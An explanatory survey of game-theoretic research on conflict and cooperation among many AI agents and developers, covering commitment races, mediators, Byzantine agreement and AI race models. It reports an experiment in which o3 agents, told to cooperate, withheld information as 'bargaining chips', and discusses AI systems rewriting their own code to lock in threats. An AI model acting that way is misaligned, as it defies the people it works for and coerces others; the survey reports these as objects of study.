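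Even well-intentioned commitments can lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One regards any demand for more than its Nash bargaining share as bullying, where the Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. These solutions can recommend different splits, so each system may see the other as a bully and start a war that neither can call off.

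One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, while people struggle to make lifelong commitments at will. How firmly AI systems will be able to commit is still uncertain. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the mechanisms they might use and describes their practical problems.

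In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same. They could agree to withdraw demands that turn out to be incompatible, but a system that will back down gives the other a reason to demand more.

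Kokotajlo and the Center on Long-Term Risk illustrate the race to commit with two agents. More agents make a conflict more likely. Suppose each agent has an independent 10% chance of rashly locking in a demand for 60% of the total, and agents that don't lock in a demand give way. Two such demands are enough for a conflict. The chance of at least two is 1% with two agents, 26% with ten and more than 99.9% with a hundred.

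### Can capable agents avoid the race?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent can refuse to look at the other's commitment until it has made its own, and take as long as it likes to decide. If both do this, neither gains by committing first, and both have reason to choose a demand that the other is likely to find acceptable.

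The essay also proposes a way to keep small mistakes from becoming disasters. Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each agent's losses make it destroy a little more of the other's share, but the amounts shrink and the process ends with 47% each, so they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

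This calculation works only for two agents. If three agents applied the same rule to one another, then whenever they all lost a point, each would destroy half a point from each of the other two. Every agent would therefore lose another full point, and the destruction would continue until nothing was left. To prevent this, each agent would have to divide its punishment among the others, or punish only those who demanded too much.

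The essay's author later reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument that agents can refuse to look. An agent may benefit from giving way to a rigid opponent that committed without knowing the agent would do so, because the agent's willingness to give way can't have encouraged the commitment. But if agents reason like this, rigid commitments succeed after all, and the race to commit may return. The author still thought the proposal might limit the damage when demands overlap slightly.

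### Making conflict cheaper

Another approach is to reduce the harm done when agents' demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with, and usually makes them all better off. The agents don't need to agree on a fair split.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a future AI system. A demands half of the influence. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Before negotiating, both can adopt programs that keep these demands but have each agent try to take control without the device if negotiation fails. The demands still conflict, but the result is less destructive. In a similar scheme, agents agree to accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

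An agent can also adopt a surrogate goal, something it cares about mainly so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. If the agent gives in to threats against the surrogate goal as often as it gave in to threats before, a threatener has no reason to prefer the original target. When the threatener carries out a threat, the damage is smaller.

Agents might still refuse to take part, because the other side may demand more if conflict becomes less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore examines a condition called participation independence, under which an agent's demands stay the same whether or not the other takes part. Agents may also prefer different improvements and have to bargain over which to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) gives conditions under which two players would each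 choose to take part and lose no more than if they had conceded everything. These conditions include assumptions about how each player expects non-participants to behave, which the Center wants to test further.

The definition of a safe Pareto improvement covers any number of agents, but larger groups have more trouble adopting one. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' basic scheme, players return to their original strategies unless they all propose the same improvement. If each player independently proposes it with probability 90%, a pair adopts it 81% of the time, a group of ten 35% of the time and a group of a hundred about 0.003% of the time.

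There may also be no improvement that suits everyone. A war between two players harms both, so both can gain by simulating it instead of fighting. But a third player may benefit when its rivals fight, as the weakest shot does in a three-person duel. Replacing the war with a simulation would make that player worse off unless the others compensated it. The two rivals could still make the change without compensating the third player, but it would not be safe for all three.

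### Aggressive demands under unanimity

Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, analyse commitments among three or more players who divide a fixed sum. At the start of each round, every player can commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen share. Each commitment holds with probability ρ and fails otherwise, for example because new information gives a negotiator an excuse to back down. A randomly chosen player then proposes a split. If too few players accept, all the players try again in the next round, when the sum is worth less to them. Miettinen and Vanberg consider only equilibria in which players' strategies do not depend on earlier rounds.

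If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which all players make the most aggressive demands that could succeed. Suppose there are three players, ρ is 0.5 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Each player demands 45%, hoping that the other two commitments will fail. A player whose commitment has failed accepts 27%, because waiting for the next round is worth that much. The players can therefore agree only if at most one commitment holds.

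No player gains by demanding less. To allow a deal when another player's commitment also holds, a player would have to cut its demand to the 27% left after one player takes 45% and the other takes 27%. It can expect 27% from waiting anyway.

With n players, at most one commitment holds with probability

(1 − ρ)ⁿ + nρ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which falls quickly as n grows. The table gives the resulting delay for ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Its last column shows how reliable commitments must be for an efficient equilibrium to exist as well.

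| Players | Chance of agreement in each round | Average number of rounds | Share of the original value that survives the delay | Lowest ρ for an efficient equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 91% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 19% | 5.3 | 70% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 93 | 10% | 0.92 |

In the efficient equilibrium, each player demands an equal share and all agree at once. This equilibrium no longer holds when commitments often fail, because a player can demand a little more and hope to collect what another player's failed commitment frees up. At least one failure is more likely in a larger group. With a hundred players, the probability ρ that a commitment holds must be at least 0.993 to remove the temptation to demand more.

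AI systems might be able to make commitments that reliable, which would make the efficient equilibrium possible. But the aggressive equilibrium would also remain, and it would become worse. With ten players and ρ = 0.95, the chance of agreement in any given round would be about one in 50 billion.

AI agents might also negotiate much more often than diplomats. Miettinen and Vanberg show that as the time between rounds approaches zero, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but the most aggressive equilibrium leaves the players with almost nothing. In another equilibrium, the players wait for just one commitment to fail. Larger groups do better in this one because the first failure comes sooner. If each commitment fails about once a year and the discount rate is 10% a year, three players keep 97% of the value and ten keep 99%. These results assume that players can renew their commitments as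 quickly as they negotiate.

Miettinen and Vanberg prove that under any rule that lets a proposal pass without everyone's consent, even one that requires all players but one, agreement is immediate and no player commits to demanding more than it could expect from waiting. A proposer leaves out whoever demands most, so players undercut one another to avoid exclusion.

With two players, any rule short of unanimity lets one of them decide alone, so this remedy needs at least three players. The results can be very unequal. With three players, majority rule and δ at 0.9, the proposer takes 70%, one partner gets 30% and the third player gets nothing. The model also assumes that agreement is worth having and that players accept the result when outvoted. A state that expects a vote on AI development to threaten its security may accept neither the voting rule nor the result.

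### Majorities that cannot settle

The immediate agreement under majority rule also depends on the game ending once a proposal passes. Suppose instead that three players divide 100 by majority vote and can always vote again. They begin with an equal split. Ann and Bob then vote to take 50 each and leave Carol with nothing. Carol offers Ann 60 and keeps 40, which both prefer. Bob then offers Carol 50 and keeps the other 50, leaving Ann with nothing.

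No split is safe from this. A pair can do better unless it already holds all 100. If every pair held 100, the three pairs' holdings would add up to 300. That sum counts each player twice, so the players would hold 150 between them, but there is only 100 to divide. The core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for its members, is therefore empty.

Two players never have this problem, because a player alone can refuse a deal but can't impose another one. Every split that uses the whole 100 is therefore in the core. The two may argue for a long time over which split to choose, but no coalition can overturn the one they choose.

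The problem remains in larger groups under any rule short of unanimity. If nine of ten players can decide, the nine with the smallest shares hold no more than 90% of the total, and they can vote to divide the rest among themselves. To keep a division stable without giving everyone a veto, a group has to limit new votes or let players bind themselves to a deal.

A binding deal brings back the commitment race. If Ann and Bob sign a contract that neither can leave, Carol can no longer tempt either of them away, so each pair has a reason to sign before another pair does. Giving one player a veto also makes the outcome stable, but it is a bad one for the others. If every deal needs Ann's consent and one other vote, the only split in the core gives Ann all 100, because Ann and Carol can take and share anything Bob holds, and Ann and Bob can do the same to Carol.

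## Communication among many agents

Contracts and bonds change behaviour because someone enforces them. Without an enforcer, players can still use cheap talk, which means messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. Cheap talk achieves nothing in a single round of the shared-tool game, because each developer does better by keeping its unit, whatever it has promised. Talk is more useful when both players want to avoid the same bad outcome. It can help further if a trusted party gives each player private advice.

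### What a mediator adds

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one goes, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and each gets 0. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) uses these payoffs for a version of the game of chicken.

Without communication, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always stops. In the third, each driver tosses its own coin, so they crash a quarter of the time and each gets an average payoff of 2.5. A traffic light that shows green to one driver, chosen with equal probability, and red to the other raises both averages to 3. Neither driver gains by disobeying, because a driver who sees red expects the other to go.

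A mediator, a trusted party that recommends actions in private, can improve on the traffic light. It picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: the first driver goes, the second driver goes, or both stop. It then tells each driver only that driver's instruction. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will stop, and gets 5 by going. A driver who hears "stop" knows only that the other is equally likely to stop or go, and expects 2.5 whether it stops or goes, so it has no reason to disobey. Each driver averages 3.33. This is a correlated equilibrium, a joint lottery over actions in which no player gains by ignoring its instruction.

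The scheme works only if each driver's instruction stays private. A driver who knew that both had been told to stop would go instead, for a payoff of 5 rather than 4.

Two drivers can reproduce the traffic light by talking. Each says "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, and the first driver goes if the words match. But talking can't reproduce the mediator's private instructions, because both players in a plain conversation know every message (Vida and Forges, 2011, *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*). The drivers can therefore only choose among the three equilibria they already had, and no mixture of those gives both drivers more than 3.

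### How a larger group replaces the mediator

Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that a group of at least four can draw an outcome at random by conversation alone, with each member learning only its own part. Two players cannot do this by themselves, but the method still works for a two-player game if bystanders help pass the messages.

*Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) builds on this procedure. The possible outcomes can be pictured as a deck of cards, with more cards for likelier outcomes. One player secretly picks a card and tells a second player. A third secretly picks a rule that exchanges each card for another or leaves it as it is, and tells a fourth. Applying the rule to the chosen card gives the card that decides the outcome. At this point no player knows both the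 card and the rule, and the outcome is random as long as either choice is random. The players then exchange disguised messages from which each can work out only its own instruction.

Two players send each of these later messages to the same receiver. If one player changes the message, the receiver gets two versions and knows that someone has lied.

After catching a lie, the group must still choose its actions, and the liar might profit from the confusion. Laclau and colleagues therefore have the players run eleven versions of the procedure at once: the main version, six in which a different pair never communicates directly, and four in which a different player sends nothing. If someone disrupts the main version, the players use any of the six pair versions that is still undisrupted. If all six were disrupted too, the players compare records, identify the liar and use the version in which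 that player sends nothing. This works for essentially every correlated equilibrium of a finite four-player game, but it assumes that only one player lies during the main exchange.

Three players usually also need a way to punish, meaning that the others can make any single deviator worse off than under the mediator's plan. In 2003, Elchanan Ben-Porath published a three-player procedure that relies on such punishment and finishes within a fixed number of rounds. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) prove that no procedure with a fixed limit on rounds can work for every three-player game, because at some point the threat of punishment stops deterring anyone. A procedure of random length does work, and its average length does not depend on the payoffs.

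These impossibility results show that some equilibria need a mediator. In other games, two or three players may manage by talking.

### Two players with envelopes or encryption

Two players can also replace a mediator if they have more than conversation. In *Correlation Without Mediation*, Ben-Porath (1998) showed that they can come arbitrarily close to a correlated equilibrium, using urns or envelopes as well as talk, according to Vida and Forges. There are two main conditions. Each player must have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the original game, and the mediator's plan must give each player more than its worst equilibrium payoff. The crossing game meets both conditions, since its equilibria give a driver 5, 2.5 or 1 and the mediator's plan gives a driver 3.33. If one driver cheats, the other can respond by going, leaving the cheater with at most 1.

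Dodis and colleagues replace the envelopes with encryption. Their method uses a type of encryption that lets someone add a number to an encrypted message without being able to read it. In outline, it works as follows for two drivers, Ann and Bob:

1. Ann encrypts the three possible pairs of instructions, shuffles them and sends them to Bob.
2. Bob picks one pair at random and disguises it so that Ann can't recognise which one it is. He also adds a secret number to his own encrypted instruction. He sends the result back.
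3. Ann decrypts the pair. She can read her own instruction, but Bob's is hidden behind his secret number. She returns Bob's part to him.
4. Bob subtracts the secret number and reads his instruction.

At each step, the players prove that they followed the rules, without revealing their secrets. The method assumes that neither player has enough computing power to break the encryption with more than negligible probability. It also can't force anyone to be honest, because a player caught cheating can still choose its own action.

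Another problem with conversations between two players is that one may learn what it wants and then stop cooperating. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) studies players who each hold a piece of a secret. Suppose two companies each hold half of a code. Learning it together is worth 1 to each, learning it alone is worth 3, and not learning it is worth 0. If they exchange halves only once, each does better by withholding its half.

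The solution is to hold many exchanges, of which only one, chosen at random, reveals the code. The others produce a dummy, which the companies can recognize only after both have sent their parts. Let α be the probability that a given exchange is the real one. A company that holds back its part gets 3 with probability α. Otherwise the other company stops cooperating and neither learns the code. Holding back is therefore better than cooperating only if 3α is greater than 1. With α at one third, the companies need three exchanges on average. If learning the code alone were worth 100, they would need 100 exchanges on average.

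Larger groups avoid this delay. If any two of three players can reconstruct the secret, one player can't keep the secret from the others by withholding a piece, and two exchanges are enough on average. Four players can also correct a false piece, so their procedure works even if nobody knows how much the others value the secret. Abraham and colleagues (2007) prove that with two players, the length of the conversation must in general depend on the payoffs.

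Vida and Forges also hide the decisive exchange, but without encryption. Their two players each receive a private signal before they talk. The signals are related, which helps the players coordinate, much as shared random numbers helped programs that simulate one another.

### Agreement when someone lies

With more than two players, a liar can also tell different players different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagine a commander who sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

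A lone lieutenant can obey the commander, but with two lieutenants, one traitor is enough to make the problem unsolvable. Suppose a loyal commander orders an attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it.

Now suppose both lieutenants are loyal and the commander is the traitor. The commander tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully reports its order to the first. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so it must attack here too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey its order and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do different things. Further discussion doesn't help them if the traitor lies consistently.

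*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three computers are not enough to tolerate one faulty machine, although engineers had generally assumed they were.

A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what the commander said, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two correct reports out of three. If the commander is the one liar, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same decision.

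In general, a group needs at least 3t + 1 members to tolerate t liars. To prove this, Lamport and colleagues suppose a smaller group had a method for doing it. Three generals could then use that method by each acting as about a third of the group, or at most t members. One traitor would control at most t members, so the method would still work. Three generals could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

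Approximate agreement is no easier. The same limit applies if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

The basic method also requires many more messages as the number of liars grows. A count of its steps gives 9 messages for one liar among four generals, 156 for two among seven, and 3,609 for three among ten. At these minimum group sizes, every general needs a direct link to every other.

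The minimum group size no longer applies if generals sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge. If a treacherous commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other, the lieutenants can show each other the signed orders. Both then know that the commander is a traitor and follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. A treacherous lieutenant can't invent an order, because it can't forge the commander's signature. This method works for any number of traitors, as long as the loyal generals can reach one another without going through a traitor.

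A group that takes a majority vote on its members' own reports still needs more honest members than liars, even with signatures. With t liars, it needs at least 2t + 1 members, the number Pease and colleagues give for groups with digital signatures.

All these methods also assume that a general can tell when a message is missing. This assumption may fail for AI agents that reply after unpredictable delays, because a slow agent looks the same as a silent one.

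### When coalitions deviate too

An ordinary equilibrium only rules out gains by one player acting alone. In their 2006 paper, Abraham and colleagues define an equilibrium as k-resilient if no member of a coalition of up to k players can gain when its members change strategies together. The definition covers coalitions in which only one member benefits, because one player might bribe, threaten or hijack the rest.

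Other players may behave in ways nobody predicted. In studies of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, almost 70% of users shared nothing, while the top 1% of sharing computers provided nearly half of all responses. The users who shared the most took on a burden with no obvious benefit to themselves. Abraham and colleagues call an equilibrium t-immune if up to t players can do anything without making the others worse off. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium also ensures that no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, even when t other players behave unpredictably.

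The paper applies these definitions to groups that want to compute something from private information without revealing that information, such as rival companies that want the median of their confidential figures. The table gives the group size that the paper's methods require when the group could do the computation with a trusted mediator and players want to learn the result.

| What the method uses | Number of players must exceed | Minimum for k = 1, t = 0 | Minimum for k = 1, t = 1 | Minimum for k = 3, t = 1 |
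|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Private messages and knowledge of payoffs | 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Cryptography | 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Cryptography and knowledge of payoffs | k + 2t | 2 | 4 | 6 |

With cryptography, a deviating player may still gain a very small amount, for example by guessing a key.

Abraham and colleagues (2007) studied when players can replace a mediator in any game. Private messages are enough if there are more than 3k + 3t players. With 3k + 3t or fewer, the players generally need to know one another's payoffs and have a way to punish deviators. Even these conditions are not enough with 2k + 3t players or fewer.

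Cryptography lowers the requirement to more than k + 3t players, or more than k + t if they have a public key infrastructure, a trusted system that links each player to its signing key. With one self-interested deviator (k = 1) and one malicious player (t = 1), adding this infrastructure reduces the minimum from five players to three. The players must trust the infrastructure instead of a mediator. Abraham and colleagues think this may be more practical on the internet, where groups change too often to find and hire a mediator each time.

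### Do copies of one AI model count as separate players?

In these theorems, t is the largest number of players that might misbehave at the same time. Adding players helps only if they are unlikely to misbehave together.

Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of becoming a liar. If the agents fail independently, the chance that there are too many liars to reach agreement without signatures is 5% in a group of four, 1.3% in a group of ten, and less than one in a billion in a group of a hundred. But if all the agents are copies of one model with a flaw that makes them lie together, the chance is 10% for every group size.

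Using a few different models may not be enough. If 99 agents run on three models, with 33 copies of each, the group can tolerate 32 liars, so a flaw that affects every copy of one model produces one liar too many. This is the situation in Lamport and colleagues' proof, where three generals each simulate a third of a larger group. If 100 agents are split evenly across four models, one flawed model produces 25 liars, and the group can tolerate 33.

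Copies can still count as separate players for other kinds of failure. If an attacker takes over one agent's account or sends it a misleading document, the other copies may be unaffected. The number of independent players therefore depends on the cause of the failure as well as the number of models. Whether copies would deviate together as a coalition depends on whose goals they serve.

Honest agents can also agree on a mistake. Lamport and colleagues point out that their methods only ensure that everyone uses the same information, which may be wrong. If ten copies misread a document in the same way, they will agree immediately, and a vote among them will be no more reliable than one copy's answer.

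The theorems also assume that players know who sent each message. If one agent can secretly open 50 accounts, it can prevent agreement among 100 honest agents, because it then controls a third of the 150 apparent players. Signatures help only if each agent keeps its key secret from the others.

### Language models that withhold information

Agents can also fail to communicate when nobody has a reason to lie. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested groups of ten language-model agents over 20 rounds, with every agent in a group using the same model. They divided 100 pieces of information among the agents and gave each agent two tasks at a time, each of which needed four pieces.

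The agents could see who held each piece and ask for it. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. Each agent earned money only for completing its own tasks, but all had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks on average by always asking, sharing and submitting.

The researchers ran eight models five times each. They then repeated the experiment with one side of the exchange automated. In one version, the system made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully and the agents decided what to ask for and when to submit their tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

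| Model | Normal conditions | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did badly mainly because they withheld information. The tasks were not too hard for o3, which performed almost perfectly when the system answered its requests.

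The agents' written reasoning supports this for o3. About 39% of its private notes described withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and the agent would have lost nothing by giving it away.

The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Under normal conditions, it answered 95% of requests truthfully. It completed far fewer tasks when an automated system made the requests, even though this should have made cooperation easier. The system asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with the number of messages.

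The paper's title also suggests a stronger pattern than the results show. Across the eight models, general ability and task completion had almost no correlation (0.16, p = 0.71). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate positive or negative correlation, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

Small changes improved the results considerably. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of the payment for a task, almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to about 100. GPT-5-mini's output doubled when the agents were explicitly told to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. Hiding the other agents' earnings, the public messages and each agent's own notes from earlier rounds helped most models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

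The ten agents used the same model but did not act as one player. Each had its own information and earnings, and some treated copies of themselves as trading rivals.

Yadav and colleagues did not vary the size of the group, but a calculation suggests how size might matter. It assumes that agents answer 60% of requests, as o3 did, and start with equal shares of the 100 pieces. After one round of requests to the original holders, an agent has all four pieces for a given task 41% of the time in a group of two, 17% in a group of ten and 13% in a group of a hundred. An agent in a pair starts with about half of the pieces it needs, while an agent in a larger group depends on others for nearly all of them. It never needs more than four pieces from others, however, so most of the decline occurs by the time the group reaches ten.

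## Races among several AI developers

Safety work takes time, so a careful AI developer in a race risks letting a rival finish first. The agents that withheld information from one another faced no such trade-off, because they had nothing to lose by sharing it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between any number of AI teams.

### How teams trade safety for speed

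Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures hostility between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, ability matters more than cutting corners.

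Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. In equilibrium all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The extra danger costs it ε, but only if it wins, so the average cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

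s = μ/(e × n),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Extra teams make everyone less careful because each team's precautions are less likely to be the ones that count. Only the product of e and n matters, so doubling the number of teams does as much harm as doubling the hostility between them.

Now suppose every team knows all the capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team must lower its own to s − Δ to draw level. It would then get s − Δ by winning, compared with (1 − e) × s by letting the leader win. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to compete. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and an eleventh with ten.

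If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely when there are more teams. But adding teams also makes a team of any given capability less careful. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when e is 0.5.

| Maximum capability μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
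|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 4 | 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

When μ is 4 and teams know only their own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two. The risk is lowest, at 3.1%, with four teams and rises to 12.5% with seven. For any value of μ, adding enough teams pushes the risk towards 100%. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams always add danger when no team knows any capability, even its own, but by their own formula the risk when μ is 4 stays at zero for up to eight teams.

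Hostility raises the risk in all three cases. With five teams, μ at 4 and all capabilities public, increasing hostility (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 27% to 45%. Knowing capabilities is also dangerous, because a team that knows its position knows how much safety it has to give up. Monitoring helps players in repeated games, but this race happens only once, and the model has no way for teams to check each other's precautions and agree to keep them.

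Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds another remedy to the model, in the form of a promise firms make in advance to donate part of the prize to good causes. If the winner must give everything away, no firm has a reason to cut safety in order to win. However, firms may value those causes less than their own profits.

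Firms in a larger race are more willing to pledge the whole prize, because the race they want to escape is much worse. With e at 0.5, μ at 2 and capabilities public during the race, two firms would make this pledge even if they considered the donation 42% as bad as a disaster. That figure rises to 67% for five firms and 81% for ten.

The promise takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm can stay out and still benefit from a safer race. But this also lets any one firm block the agreement, and a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without it would lose by signing. Bova and colleagues add that a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to break its promise.

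### A fixed market shared more ways

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race with many rounds. Developers earn money from intermediate products in every round, and whoever completes the last step first wins a large prize B. A developer that skips safety work moves s times as fast but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. If k of N developers play safe and nobody detects the others, each safe developer earns

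b/(k + s(N − k)) − c

per round, and each unsafe one earns

sb/(k + s(N − k)).

Here b is the value of the whole market and c is the cost of safety work. The table uses b = 4, s = 1.5 and c = 1, and leaves out the prize and the risk of a setback.

| Players | Each earns if all are safe | Each earns if all are unsafe | A lone unsafe player earns | Each earns if all are safe and b grows with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
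| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.0 |

With five developers, safe development loses money even if everyone does it. Much of this loss comes from dividing the same market into smaller shares while each developer's safety costs stay the same, rather than from competition itself. If the market grew in proportion to the number of developers, each would receive a payoff of 1.0 when all developed safely, no matter how many there were.

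Adding developers increases the temptation to be the only unsafe one if the market grows with them, but not if the market is fixed. In the fixed market, switching to unsafe work when everyone else is safe adds 1.4 per round to a developer's payoff with two developers and 1.29 with five. In the growing market, it adds 1.73 with five, because a faster developer can take customers from more rivals.

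The prize has a separate effect. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When the prize is close and far larger than the earnings from each round, everyone is better off if all play safe once the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33% here. This threshold is the same for any number of players. But safety spreads more readily than unsafe play only if the chance of a setback exceeds

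1 − 1/(N × Hₙ × s),

where Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. This second threshold is 78% with two players, 94% with five and 98% with ten. Between the two thresholds, developers skip safety although they would all do better by keeping it.

The gap is wider because each player gets 1/N of the prize if everyone is safe, while a single unsafe player gets all of it. Sharing a fixed sum doesn't cause the wider gap, since the size of the prize cancels out of this calculation. The same difference in shares made it harder for a large group of sellers to keep prices high.

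Market size matters again in a long race, where earnings from each round count for more than the distant prize. If nobody detects unsafe work, universal safety is better for the group only when the chance of a setback exceeds Nc/b. If the market b is fixed at 4, this threshold is 50% for two developers, 75% for three and 100% for four. If b grows in proportion to N, the threshold stays at 50%. Han and colleagues set b at 6 in their simulations of long races among five developers, which leaves each safe developer a profit of 0.2 per round.

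Race models also include developers that play safe until another developer doesn't. When the chance of a setback exceeds 25%, these developers do better in a long race without detection than developers that never play safe, whatever the group size. That threshold depends on payoff formulas that leave out the setback risk for these developers after they start skipping safety in response. If they faced the same risk as everyone else, the threshold would be 50% with two players and 75% with three.

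Developers may also compete with only some of their rivals. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed up to 1,024 simulated developers on networks and had neighbours race in pairs. On a square grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as when every developer raced every other. On networks with a few highly connected developers, unsafe play fell in most of the conditions tested. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected firms. But each race has only two players, so the results don't show what happens when many developers compete for a single prize.

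### People in a two-player race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) put pairs of people recruited online in a similar race. Safe work moved a player forward by one step and unsafe work by one and a half. Each round's payoffs were those in the two-player row of the table above, with 0.6 for a safe player facing an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

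The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it. A winner or tied player could then lose everything. The probability of this was its share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losing players always kept their earnings from the rounds.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. People did not play safe significantly more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their willingness to take gambles, measured before the race, did not predict how often they chose unsafe work.

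One reason the maximum mattered so little may be that, under the rules, a single unsafe round is enough to beat someone who always plays safe. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, that round has only a 10% chance of losing everything. The average payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if both players stay safe throughout. With five players and the payoffs of Han and colleagues, the same move would give about 90 instead of 18.

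Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rival's last move. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of that player choosing unsafe work next were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen it. People who began with an unsafe round also tended to play more unsafe rounds later.

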